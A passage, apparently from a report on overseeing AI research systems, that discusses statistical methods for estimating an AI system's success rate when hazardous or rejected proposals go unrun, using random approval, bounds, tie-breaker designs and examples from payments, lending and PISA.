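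Even wide bounds can be enough to make a decision if the threshold lies outside them. A laboratory that required a 50% success rate before extending autonomy could refuse without knowing anything about the excluded proposals. If it required 25%, its decision would depend on how many of those proposals would have succeeded.

### Which way the bias runs

In most systems that statisticians study, operators avoid an action because they expect it to do badly. Sachdeva and colleagues make this point about recommendation software, where the items that never appear are likely to be ones that users wouldn't want, so it is sensible to assume the worst about them by default. A hazard rule instead excludes proposals because they are dangerous, and danger has no fixed relation to the chance of success.

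Excluded proposals could plausibly do better than eligible ones. Overseers rejected most of the 640 because they doubted the idea, and many of the best proposals are missing from that group because they were approved. If danger was the only objection to an excluded proposal, its chance of success may be closer to that of the approved group. But a proposal can be hazardous because its design is careless, and careless designs tend to fail. Ambitious projects also fail more often than routine ones.

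Ambition can lower a proposal's chance of success while raising the value of the research. Suppose 10% of the excluded proposals would succeed, but each success would be worth ten ordinary ones. A laboratory that treats them like eligible proposals assumes 24 successes instead of the true 16, which overstates the overall success rate by 0.8 percentage points. It also assumes they would produce 24 units of value, when the true figure is 160. Worst-case bounds are much less helpful for value than for success, because they require a maximum, and nobody knows the most a research project could be worth.

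### When the exclusion rule changes

Suppose the system and its proposals stay the same for two quarters, with a true success rate of 24%, but in the second quarter the laboratory widens its rule and excludes 320 rejected proposals instead of 160. The laboratory still assumes that excluded proposals do as well as eligible ones. If 48 of the 160 newly excluded proposals would have succeeded, the success rate among the remaining 480 falls from 15% to 10%, and the overall record drops from 20% to 16%. If only 8 would have succeeded, the rate among the remaining proposals rises to about 18%, and the overall record rises to nearly 23%. Someone who saw only the trend would think the system had got worse in the first case and better in the second.

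A team that wants more autonomy for its system could exploit this by readily classifying weak proposals as dangerous. The team wouldn't have to be dishonest, since many proposals carry some risk and somebody has to decide how much is too much.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science, offers a real case. Its rules let each country exclude up to 5% of students, for example those with an intellectual disability or very little knowledge of the test language. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)* lists sixteen countries and economies that exceeded the limit, including Denmark at 11.6%. It estimates that, with a correlation of 0.5 between performance and the tendency to be excluded, leaving out 5% of students raises the average score by about 5 points and leaving out 10% raises it by about 10, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points.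 The bias formula also gives roughly 5 points for a 5% share and a gap of 100 points.

In the 2025 round, Catalonia discarded 23% of its sample, according to Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026). On the OECD's model, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, that would add roughly 12 to 20 points. Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reported that the invalid results showed Catalonia improving in all three subjects since 2022 and ranking above the Spanish and OECD averages, in a round that was Spain's worst in a decade. According to Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable* (2026), the Catalan education department had already announced that the scores couldn't be compared with those of other territories or earlier years. The scores therefore can't establish whether Catalan students improved.

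Comparing two AI systems raises the same problem. Say each makes 1,000 proposals. The laboratory excludes 50 from the first system and estimates 200 successes among the rest, so the overall success rate is between 20% and 25%. It excludes 250 from the second and estimates 180 successes, so the rate is between 18% and 43%. The first system has more measured successes, but the second could easily be better. The second may have more exclusions because it proposes more dangerous work, or only because whoever screened its proposals was more cautious.

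PISA deals with this by capping exclusions, which is reasonable when including another student means giving that student a difficult two hours. A laboratory can't do the same, because a cap could force dangerous projects into the draw. Whether it is comparing two systems or two quarters, it can instead drop from both records every kind of proposal that was excluded from either. In the example with the widened rule, the laboratory would remove the first-quarter results that the new rule would have excluded, leaving about 30 of the 40 drawn projects. The comparison would then be fair but noisier, and it would cover only the work that both rules allow. If the two systems propose different mixtures of that work, the laboratory should also compare them within each type of project.

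### Limiting the claim to eligible proposals

The simplest honest response is to report a success rate only for the proposals that were not excluded. In the example, an estimated 176 of those 840 proposals would succeed, or 21%. Statisticians call the general technique trimming. They discard the cases without overlap and estimate the answer for the rest. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) defends such changes of target population because they avoid extreme weights, which makes the estimate less noisy and more reliable for the population it covers.

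Susmann and colleagues object that researchers who trim abandon their original question, and that readers often can't tell whom the trimmed result describes, because researchers have to infer from the data which cases had overlap. The second objection is weaker for a laboratory, which wrote the exclusion rule and can print it beside the result. The first still applies, because the laboratory wanted to know how the system would do with everything it proposes, and the 21% covers only the proposals that the rule didn't exclude.

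People quoting the number can also easily forget the restriction. Reporting it as "21% of eligible and approved proposals, with 16% of all proposals excluded" makes this less likely and lets readers calculate the worst-case bounds themselves.

### Modelling the excluded proposals

A laboratory that wants a narrower range has to assume something about how excluded proposals relate to eligible ones. The obvious method is to extrapolate with a model, as lenders do in reject inference. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the assumption behind this "strong and unverifiable", because the model has to be accurate in a region where no outcomes have been observed. Random approvals can't correct the model's forecasts for excluded proposals.

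Predicting the missing outcomes sometimes works well. In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, methods that filled the gaps with a good regression model were among the better performers, but they did substantially worse when the model had fewer input features. The researchers could measure this because their datasets contained the outcome of every action, whereas a laboratory has no outcomes for the proposals it excludes.

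Khan and colleagues suggest replacing the prediction with a limit on how fast outcomes can change between similar cases. Suppose the laboratory scores each proposal's hazard from 0 to 1, and the excluded proposals score 0.2 above the nearest eligible ones, which succeed 15% of the time. If the success rate can change by at most 5 points for each 0.1 of hazard, then between 5% and 25% of the excluded proposals would succeed, and the overall rate is between 18.4% and 21.6%. With a limit of 20 points, the overall rate is between 17.6% and 26.4%. Trying several limits shows how much the conclusion depends on the limit chosen. Results from eligible proposals can show that a limit is too tight for those proposals, but not whether it holds for the excluded ones.

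The method has worked on real data in a related problem. Some computer science conferences assign reviewers to papers partly at random, to stop reviewers from colluding to get each other's work. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used this randomness to estimate how other assignment rules would have affected review quality, including at a conference with 8,450 papers. Some reviewer-paper pairs had no chance of occurring under the actual rule. For these, the researchers assumed either that similar pairs produce similar reviews or that a better match never produces a worse review, and each assumption narrowed the worst-case range considerably.

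They treated reviewers who submitted nothing at all differently, filling in the average score because these people had probably just been busy. A laboratory could likewise use the average for projects lost to a power failure, but it shouldn't for projects it left out because of their content.

Evidence is best close to the cutoff. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) compare cases just on either side of a decision boundary. They test the method on an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got coupons. Their estimate holds only for customers near the boundary, unless they assume that the difference between the effects of two actions is the same for everyone. The method would help a laboratory that was thinking of relaxing its rule slightly, since proposals just inside the rule are some guide to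 those just outside, but it wouldn't help with the most dangerous proposals.

The laboratory can also use expert forecasts if it keeps them separate from measured results, as Shen and colleagues do for their cardiac arrest patients.

### A small chance for borderline cases

All of these methods work around missing outcomes. The laboratory could observe some of those outcomes by giving borderline proposals a low probability of approval instead of zero. If 60 of the 160 are borderline and each has a 5% chance, the laboratory would carry out about 3 of them per quarter, and the gap between the worst-case bounds would shrink from 16 points to 10, before accounting for sampling error.

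With so few draws, that sampling error is large. Douglas and colleagues give a condition under which sampling a previously excluded action is certain to reduce the mean squared error, which combines bias and noise. For $m$ borderline proposals with success rate $\mu$, it requires an approval probability above

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,(m+1)}$$

To improve on an estimate that counts every borderline proposal as a failure, a laboratory with 60 such proposals has to draw about 4% of them if 40% would succeed, and about 11% if 15% would. In both cases, that is enough to expect about one success. A laboratory with a reasonable guess at the success rate would need more draws to improve on that guess.

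If the probability has to be much lower than this, the laboratory may do better to treat those proposals as excluded when it calculates the record. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) tested a similar trade-off in simulations. In one design, trimming the region that counted as having enough data cut the largest weighting ratio from 572 to 39, but the intervals typically became about 7% wider because more cases relied on worst-case bounds.

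The laboratory can't use statistics to decide whether the information is worth the danger. At a random approval rate of 5%, it should expect to run about 12 projects a year that it had reason to worry about. Running them in a smaller or more isolated form would reduce the risk, but the results would then apply to the restricted version, not to the project the system proposed.

### Autonomy over the excluded class

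With a strict exclusion rule, a laboratory would have no results from hazardous projects until the system ran one on its own authority. The laboratory might feel that it can decide without the 160 missing proposals because it has evidence about the other 840, just as employers often promote people on the strength of easier work. But a newly promoted employee usually does the first few harder tasks under supervision, so the employer soon learns whether the promotion was a mistake.

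The worst-case bounds limit the success rate for all proposals together, but the rate for the excluded proposals could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as it could before the laboratory ran anything. The overall range is only 16 points wide because the excluded proposals are a small part of the total. The bounds can seem to support the employer's reasoning because, if the laboratory requires a success rate of 15%, the system passes even if all 160 excluded proposals would fail, sampling error aside.

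The success rate is also the wrong measure for these proposals, since the laboratory excluded them for the harm they might do. If one in ten of the 160 would cause a serious incident, full autonomy would lead to 16 serious incidents per quarter, and a record based on the other 840 could show none. The laboratory also cannot put a worst-case figure on the total damage, because damage has no natural maximum.

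So the record can't justify giving the system autonomy over the hazardous proposals that were left out. It could still be a reason to withhold that autonomy, since a system that handles ordinary projects badly is a poor candidate for dangerous ones.

The record can support autonomy over eligible work. Douglas and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate requires only that the actions the target policy might take had a chance of being selected. If the system may carry out eligible proposals without asking but must still submit hazardous ones, the 160 hazardous proposals are irrelevant and the 21% estimate applies. This holds only if somebody other than the system applies the exclusion rule, in the same way as during the draw. If the system sorted its own proposals and passed 10 of the 160 as safe, it would be carrying out a kind of work that the record doesn't cover.

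Sachdeva and colleagues recommend a looser restriction, which caps unsupported actions at a set share of a policy's choices. This did well in their experiments, where a mistake meant a misclassified image or a wrong decision about a credit card transaction. It suits hazardous research badly, because a 1% cap on such projects doesn't limit the harm any one of them can do.

Overseers can still deliberately approve a dangerous proposal, with precautions designed for it. The results show how such projects go when experienced people select and contain them, which helps overseers decide whether to approve more in the same way. But these results are again selective labels, so they don't show what the system would do with the proposals that those people turned down. If the laboratory later makes part of the excluded class eligible, it can start drawing from that part at random. The system's earlier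 successes on other kinds of proposals shouldn't count toward the new record.

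## Decision theory: how large a share of rejected proposals to approve

In the examples so far, the laboratory randomly approves 5% of rejected proposals, but that figure has not been justified. Approving a larger share provides more information, but on a fixed budget each randomly approved project displaces one that the overseers thought more promising. Much of the theory on this trade-off favors approving a large share at first and a smaller one later. Whether a laboratory should ever stop random approvals entirely depends on how far ahead it plans.

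### Apple tasting

In *Apple Tasting*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) studied a learner that inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner never finds out which discarded apples were good. Similarly, a laboratory that runs only approved proposals never finds out which rejected proposals were good.

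Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Apple Tasting*, describe the original solution. It starts with any learning program that would do well if it saw every outcome. Suppose that, out of $T$ apples, this program would wrongly taste at most $M_+$ and wrongly discard at most $M_-$. Whenever the program decides to discard an apple, the algorithm tastes it anyway with probability $\sqrt{M_-/T}$. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

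$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

The formula balances wasted tastes against wrongly discarded apples. If the algorithm randomly tastes a share $p$ of the discards, it wastes at most $pT$ tastes. A mistake in its rule for judging apples lasts until a random taste exposes it, which takes about $1/p$ wrongly discarded apples. The algorithm has at most $M_-$ such mistakes to correct, so it wrongly discards at most about $M_-/p$ apples in all. The total, $pT + M_-/p$, is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$.

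Suppose a laboratory receives 4,000 proposals a year, and its overseers would wrongly reject at most 10 of them if they saw every result and learned from it. The formula gives a share of $\sqrt{10/4{,}000}$, or 5%. If the same limit of 10 holds over four years and 16,000 proposals, the share falls to 2.5%, and the second term of the bound only doubles, from 400 mistakes to 800. Both shares assume that a wasted project and a missed success are equally bad. If missing a success is four times as bad as running a failure, the same derivation doubles the one-year share to 10%.

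The guarantee assumes that one of the rules the learner is considering separates good apples from bad ones without error. No rule can do that for research, because two nearly identical proposals can turn out differently. For noisy outcomes, Raman and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its mistakes to at most $3\sqrt{LT\log T}$ more than the best available rule makes, where $L$ measures how complex the set of possible rules is. With $L = 10$ and $T = 4{,}000$ proposals, that allows about 1,700 extra mistakes, which is too loose to help choose a share. The bound on extra mistakes per proposal does shrink toward zero as the number of proposals grows.

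The number of mistakes a learner makes while exploring also depends on what there is to find. If exactly one kind of apple is bad, the learner can taste everything and identify that kind after a single mistake. But when exactly one kind is good, it has to keep trying mostly bad kinds, and in the worst case its mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$. Research looks more like the search for one good kind. A laboratory with a batch of 800 proposals can choose which to try first, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyzes this situation. It finds that choosing the order makes some problems much easier, but the search for one good kind still leads to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ mistakes for $n$ apples.

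*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that a learner can learn by choosing its test cases with a fixed rule instead of a lottery, although it may make more mistakes on harder problems. But a fixed rule gives each rejected proposal a probability of approval of either 0 or 1, so a laboratory using one couldn't calculate a Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

### Fixed thresholds and when to stop exploring

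A decision-maker who never explores can stay wrong indefinitely. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that makes money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first lends only to applicants above a cutoff credit score, then trains a model on their repayments and uses it to decide who gets a loan. When the initial cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower initial cutoffs led to nearly optimal decisions.

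Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated updating may not help. Suppose the initial cutoff is too strict and the bank changes its model only when the model gets a recorded case wrong. If the model fits the approved cases perfectly, the bank has no reason to approve anyone it used to reject. Overseers in a laboratory are less likely to get stuck this way because they can change their minds after reading another group's paper, so the risk is greatest for ideas that nobody else is testing.

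The bank can avoid this problem by giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from such a policy are enough to learn the best policy, using inverse-probability weighting. The bank can still approve its best applicants with certainty and randomize only among the rest, as in random approval.

Wei (2020) studies when this exploration should end, for a single kind of case with an unknown success rate, in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*. Accepting a case earns $1-c$ if it succeeds and loses $c$ if it fails, while rejecting it earns nothing. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, $c$ is the success rate of the project that an exploratory one displaces. Wei expresses the decision-maker's belief about the success rate as a number of successes in a number of tries, including imaginary tries that represent its initial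 opinion.

If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to keep accepting cases while the expected benefit, including the value of the information for later decisions, is above zero. Once it no longer is, the decision-maker should stop for good, because rejected cases provide no new evidence.

Suppose $c$ is 25% and the overseers' belief about a kind of proposal is equivalent to having seen 1 success in 5 tries, or 20%. Running one more loses 0.05 successes on average. But it has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, which would raise the estimate to 2 in 6, or 33%, and each later project of that kind would then be expected to produce about 0.083 more successes than the one it displaced. Trying one is therefore worthwhile if the laboratory expects to run the equivalent of more than three later projects of that kind, after discounting. If the belief is instead equivalent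 to 20 successes in 100 tries, the estimate is still 20%, but it would take seven successes in a row to push it above 25%. Wei proves that the best policy is lenient at first and gets stricter as results accumulate.

Wei shows, however, that without discounting, a decision-maker who cares only about the average reward over an endless future should always keep some chance of acceptance. Limited exploration doesn't lower that average, but wrongly giving up on a good kind of case lowers it permanently.

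AI models change quickly, so a laboratory should heavily discount what it learns about one system's proposals. Each new model also makes the old evidence less relevant, which returns the laboratory to the lenient stage. But the overseers' own blind spots may outlast several models, so the laboratory should discount evidence about those less. Wei's model assumes a constant success rate, so it leaves out both kinds of change.

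### Tie-breaker designs

Overseers usually have some idea of which rejected proposals came close to approval, and a laboratory can use this rough ranking to choose which ones to randomize. Owen and Varian (2020), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, study a design that approves the top of a ranking, rejects the bottom and randomizes the middle. A university might award scholarships this way, flipping a coin for applicants in the middle. The design becomes an ordinary randomized trial if the middle group includes everyone, but if that group is empty, researchers can only compare people on either side of a sharp cutoff.

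Let $x$ be an applicant's rank, scaled from −1 to 1, and let $z$ be 1 for those who receive the scholarship and −1 for those who don't. The coin flips cover ranks from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is also the share of applicants in the lottery. Owen and Varian model the later outcome, such as grades, as

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z + \beta_3 xz + \varepsilon$$

This fits one straight line to the scholarship holders and another to everyone else, with $\varepsilon$ as random noise. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much more the scholarship helps highly ranked applicants.

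Compared with a sharp cutoff, a lottery that includes a share $\Delta$ of applicants makes the estimated effect more precise by a factor of $1 + 3\Delta^2(2-\Delta^2)$, which reaches 4 for a full trial. It also takes some scholarships away from the people who would benefit most, which reduces the total benefit by $N\beta_3\Delta^2/2$ for $N$ applicants. Because this loss grows with the square of $\Delta$, it is small for a small lottery. A lottery with 43% of applicants gives the university half the information of a full trial for 18% of the loss.

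If $\lambda$ is the value of greater precision for future decisions, the best $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{1-\beta_3/\lambda}$, or zero if $\beta_3$ exceeds $\lambda$. Few people can quantify $\lambda$, so Owen and Varian suggest choosing the smallest lottery that provides some fixed fraction of a full trial's information.

Students who don't get a scholarship still get grades, but a rejected proposal has no result, so a laboratory can fit only the line for the projects it ran. The precision formula still holds for the slope of that line, because each line depends only on its own group's data.

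The formulas also assume that half the cases get approved, which is far more than most laboratories have the resources for. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (Li and Owen, 2022) covers other shares. In one example, only 15% of people can receive the treatment. Randomizing within the second-highest tenth of the ranking reduces the variance of the estimated $\beta_3$ by about 40% compared with a sharp cutoff, and gives up about 2% of the short-term gain. For the same short-term gain, the best design in which a higher rank never lowers someone's chance of treatment reduces the variance by about 75%. It treats the top 14.7% and gives everyone else an equal 0.34% chance. In this model, giving all the remaining cases a tiny chance of approval is much more informative than flipping a coin for the borderline ones.

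Some of that advantage comes from assuming that success rates fall in a straight line down the ranking, because a few results from far down are then enough to determine the slope. If success rates instead fall steeply just below the cutoff and then level off, those few results are much less informative about the proposals in between.

Li and Owen also find that more randomness doesn't always bring more precision. When the approved share isn't half, and higher ranks must have at least as good a chance as lower ones, a design that favors the top can beat a full lottery on both precision and short-term gain. With 25% of cases approved, the full lottery scores 0.25 on their measure of efficiency and has no short-term gain, while a design that achieves 27% of the possible short-term gain scores 0.28. So a laboratory that can fund only a fifth of its proposals shouldn't assume that it would learn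 most by allocating its entire budget at random.

Laboratories that score proposals on several criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, can use the extension in Morrison and Owen's *Optimality in Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022). It calculates a separate approval probability for each proposal, subject to limits such as a fixed budget.

The standard tie-breaker design provides no results from the bottom of the ranking, so any claim about those proposals relies on extrapolating from higher-ranked ones. A laboratory that randomized only near misses would have no evidence of the successes among proposals dismissed outright, which made up an estimated half of the total in the earlier example. Owen and Varian mention a variant that gives the bottom group a small chance of treatment and the top group the same small chance of going untreated. A laboratory needs only the change at the bottom,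 because its top proposals already produce results.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a laboratory can run 200 projects a quarter. Of the 200 proposals its overseers would normally approve, the weakest 50 succeed 25% of the time and the other 150 succeed 45% of the time, which gives the usual average of 40%. If the laboratory reserves 40 places for randomly approved rejects, it gives up 40 of the weakest 50 projects and their 10 expected successes. The rejects succeed 15% of the time and add 6 expected successes, so the laboratory expects 4 fewer successes a quarter.

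In return, the laboratory can make a better decision about autonomy. If it believed the 40% track record and let the system run 200 of its own proposals without selection, it would get about 40 successes instead of 80. It would probably notice within a quarter, but by then it would have lost 40 successes. A draw that loses 4 successes is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing that mistake. This estimate somewhat favors the draw, since the system would presumably try to pick its better proposals.

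Overseers can also learn from the draw where their judgment is wrong. Suppose 100 of the 800 rejected proposals are of a recognizable kind that succeeds 50% of the time, and the other 700 succeed 10% of the time. If the overseers knew this, they could replace the 50 weakest approved projects with 50 of the better kind and gain 12.5 successes a quarter. But a 5% draw includes only about 5 of those 100 proposals each quarter.

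Say the overseers want 20 results of that kind before they change their policy. Ten successes in 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, just above the 25% rate of the projects they would give up. At 5 results a quarter this takes four quarters and costs 16 successes. Let $q$ be the probability that such a kind exists, and let $H$ be the number of quarters, counted from the first draw, for which the discovery would stay useful. Exploring then pays if

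$$12.5\,q\,(H - 4) > 16$$

$H$ has to be more than 5.3 quarters if the overseers are certain there is something to find, more than 6.6 if they think the chance is 50%, and almost 17 if they think it is 10%. What they learn about one model's proposals will rarely stay useful that long, though a finding about their own prejudices might.

Drawing a larger share brings the discovery forward without losing more successes in total, up to a point. With a share $s$, the draw loses $800s \times 0.10$ successes a quarter and takes $20/(100s)$ quarters to collect 20 results, so the total loss is 16 successes whatever the share. This holds only while the draw displaces the weakest approved projects, which suggests drawing 50 proposals (about 6%) instead of 40.

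A draw of 160 would finish in one quarter, but most of the projects it displaced would have a 45% chance of success, and the expected number of successes lost would rise to 38. The larger draw would bring the discovery forward by 2.2 quarters but lose 22 more successes. That is worthwhile only if the overseers are already at least 80% sure that the kind exists, and in that case they could approve some proposals of that kind directly.

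The laboratory should cut the share once further results are unlikely to change a decision. After five quarters at 5%, 30 successes in 200 draws would put the success rate of rejected proposals between about 10% and 21%, clearly below that of the weakest approved projects. If no recognizable kind of proposal stood out, the main reason to keep drawing would be to notice changes. At a 1% share, the laboratory would lose less than one success a quarter, but it would need five years to collect 20 results about a kind with 100 proposals a quarter. Raising the share for a quarter or two after each new model and lowering it in between would probably work better than keeping it constantly low.

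### Uniform, weighted and adaptive draws

A laboratory can also lower the cost by choosing more carefully which rejected proposals to draw from. The table compares three ways to use 40 places, assuming that the 200 near misses succeed 30% of the time and the 600 proposals dismissed outright succeed 10% of the time. The last two columns show how many of the 100 proposals with a 50% chance of success each draw would include, depending on where those proposals are.

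| Draw | Expected successes | Net cost in successes | Typical error in the estimate of 120 missed successes | Reached if all are near misses | Reached if all were dismissed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 4 | 44 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 from each group | 8 | 2 | 44 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Near misses only | 12 | −2 | No estimate | 20 | 0 |

Drawing 20 from each group halves the cost with no loss of precision, so it is the better choice here for measuring the track record. It finds the overseers' mistake faster if they misjudged close calls, but more slowly if they dismissed a whole kind of proposal without serious consideration. Near misses succeeded in 6 of 20 draws, or 30%, compared with 25% for the projects they displace, so drawing only near misses appears to gain successes, though the difference may be luck.

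The approval probability can also change gradually with the overseers' confidence, as it does at the payments company Stripe. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses a formula of this type, in which a language program collects a label with probability $b/(b+z)$, where $z$ is the program's confidence and $b$ sets the overall rate. A sliding scale may not be worth the trouble, though, because Owen and Varian show that when half the cases get approved, it offers no better trade-off than the three levels of a tie-breaker design.

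An adaptive rule changes the probabilities as results arrive. Brantley and colleagues use one by Helmbold and colleagues, in which the learner tastes a supposedly bad apple with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$, where $t$ is the number of apples tasted and $m$ is the number of mistakes found. After 400 tastes, the probability is 5% with no mistakes and 10% with three. A laboratory couldn't use this rule unchanged, because it suits problems where mistakes eventually run out. If 15% of the proposals tried continued to be mistaken rejections, the probability would settle near 39%. Brantley and colleagues also keep separate counts for different types of case, and a laboratory would want to do the same.

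In the example, an adaptive rule could find the good kind much sooner than four quarters. After one uniform draw, the laboratory has about 5 results from that kind, and there is an 81% chance that at least 2 are successes. If so, it could run 15 more projects of that kind the next quarter. If the kind succeeds at 50%, those 15 would produce almost 4 more successes than the projects they displaced. The laboratory could also follow a false lead. If the other 700 proposals fall into seven kinds of 100, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of those kinds also shows at least 2 successes in 5. Testing 15 more of a kind that succeeds at 10% loses only about 2 successes, so the laboratory can tolerate being wrong occasionally.

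Adaptive rules make simple averages misleading. Suppose a kind of proposal succeeds half the time, and the laboratory tries a second one only if the first succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average recorded rate is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the laboratory stops after a first failure and never runs the second trial that might have raised the recorded rate.

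Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias if every quarter's draw meets the conditions given earlier for a single draw. Each quarter's estimate is then unbiased given earlier results, and so is the average over several quarters, provided the laboratory decides in advance how much each quarter counts. Weighting quarters by the number of projects drawn would bring the bias back, because that number depends on earlier results. Kilbertus and colleagues combine data from successive policies in a similar way. But when an adaptive rule reduces the probability of drawing a kind of proposal that had poor early results, that probability can become very small, which makes the estimates noisy.

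Researchers have designed an algorithm for choosing tax audits that tries to balance these aims. A laboratory could more simply fill 16 of the 40 places by uniform random draw and the other 24 by an adaptive rule. The uniform draw would reduce successes by 1.6 a quarter and provide an unbiased estimate on its own, with a typical error of about 71 missed successes instead of 44.

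## Field evidence: random approval in payments, lending, tax audits and research grants

The benefits and drawbacks calculated so far are based on invented batches of proposals, but some organizations have tried similar methods on real cases. The payments company Stripe lets through some charges that its software would block. A German lender granted nearly 2,000 loans without scoring the applicants, and researchers working with the US tax authority have tested ways of combining random audits with targeted ones. Research funders use lotteries too, but most draw only among proposals reviewers have already judged good enough.

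### Payments

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses, and its fraud software gives every charge a risk score. As Manapat explained in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, the company at first blocked every charge that scored above 50. When it retrained the model a year later in the same way, the new version did much worse. The main reason was that Stripe had no outcomes for the charges it had blocked, so the new model could learn only from the fraud that the old one had missed. Fraudsters also change their methods, but that mattered less.

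The simplest remedy was to let through a random 5% of the charges the model would have blocked and count each one 20 times. Manapat illustrated the calculation with made-up figures for a million charges.

| Risk score | Charges | Outcomes known | Known frauds | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

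The model therefore catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the weights, the figure would be 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. Stripe can also estimate from the sample that 20,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring charges were legitimate. These charges are equivalent to good proposals that overseers reject. Without the sample, Stripe couldn't have checked a seller's complaint that it was blocking good customers.

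When a fraudulent charge goes through, the seller has to refund the money and loses roughly the price of the purchase. If Stripe blocks a legitimate charge, the seller loses a sale and perhaps a customer. In the example, letting 5,000 suspicious charges through allows 4,000 frauds and saves 1,000 legitimate sales.

Giving all rejected charges the same chance of approval lets through many that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe switched to a probability that falls as the risk score rises. In Manapat's illustrations, a charge that scores 55 has a 30% chance of approval and one that scores 65 has a 20% chance, but at a score of 100 the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Manapat suggested setting a budget for the resulting fraud losses, such as $10,000 a month. A laboratory could similarly set aside a fixed amount of compute for projects that its overseers expect to fail.

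For each charge, Stripe records the score, the probability, what the model would have done and what the company did. It can then use these records to test any number of other models or cutoffs, such as blocking only charges that score above 62. A laboratory could likewise reuse its results to check, for example, whether a panel of AI reviewers would have rejected fewer successful proposals than its overseers did.

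The falling probabilities made Stripe's figures unstable when it tracked its model's accuracy over a moving 90-day window, because a single charge approved with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 charges while it is in the window. A laboratory has far fewer cases, so very low approval probabilities would make its estimates even less stable.

Manapat also warned that charges aren't independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe has to make one decision to allow or block the whole payment session, rather than decide on each attempt separately. AI systems can easily produce ten versions of one idea, so a laboratory would do better to treat them as a single entry in the draw.

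### Lending and debt collection

A bad loan typically costs more than a fraudulent purchase, so lenders rarely approve applicants at random. One exception was Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), it granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, about 3% of the applications in the data. About 1,300 of these borrowers (66%) defaulted. At the 39% default rate of customers accepted by Kreditech's usual model, about 770 would have defaulted.

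In return, the company could check its models on people it would normally have turned away. Kozodoi and colleagues built 28 versions of a model and ranked them by how well they predicted default, first among accepted applicants and then among the unscored borrowers. The correlation between the two rankings was practically zero, so a lender that chose the version with the best results on accepted applicants would have done about as well choosing at random. However, all 28 were variants of one method and may not have differed much.

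The researchers also tested a shortcut that records every rejected applicant as a defaulter, much as a laboratory would if it assumed all its rejections were correct. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The shortcut raised accuracy slightly among accepted applicants, from 73.0% to 73.3%, but lowered it from 80.1% to 68.0% among the unscored borrowers. Without those 1,967 loans, the lender would have concluded that the shortcut improved the model.

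Kozodoi and colleagues treat the unscored borrowers as representative of everyone who applies, but their 66% default rate is too high for that. In the rest of the data, Kreditech accepted 69% of applicants, and 39% of those defaulted. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted too, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The unscored borrowers must have differed from the other applicants in some further way, perhaps because they applied at a different time. A laboratory can avoid this uncertainty by drawing its projects from the same batch of proposals its overseers have just reviewed.

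A simulation of debt collection gives some idea of the cost of making a constant share of decisions at random. In *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a lender with a million loans decides how to contact people who have fallen behind, from a text message to a home visit, and how large a discount to offer them. In 8% of cases, it chooses both at random. *JUBILEE* scores each policy by the debt recovered within nine months, minus the discount offered at the start. Randomizing lowered this score by 0.57% in one version of the simulation and 0.49% in another.

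The proportional loss is about ten times as large in the basic example, where the laboratory gives up 4 of its 80 expected successes, or 5%. It uses a fifth of its places for random approvals, and each one has a much lower chance of success than the project it displaces. Prado and colleagues caution that their figures don't establish the full economic cost. Their score differs from the cash a lender would receive and leaves out what the lender spends on contacting people, and they didn't calibrate the simulation to any real set of loans.

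The simulation also shows how much a lender gains from randomizing. In some runs, collectors made more effort with borrowers whose difficulties didn't appear in the records, so estimates from the ordinary records understated the value of a policy of home visits by about a fifth. Estimates from the randomized decisions had no error that large, but their confidence intervals were about three times as wide. Of roughly 59,000 randomized decisions, only about 1,300 to 1,450 matched any one policy the researchers wanted to evaluate.

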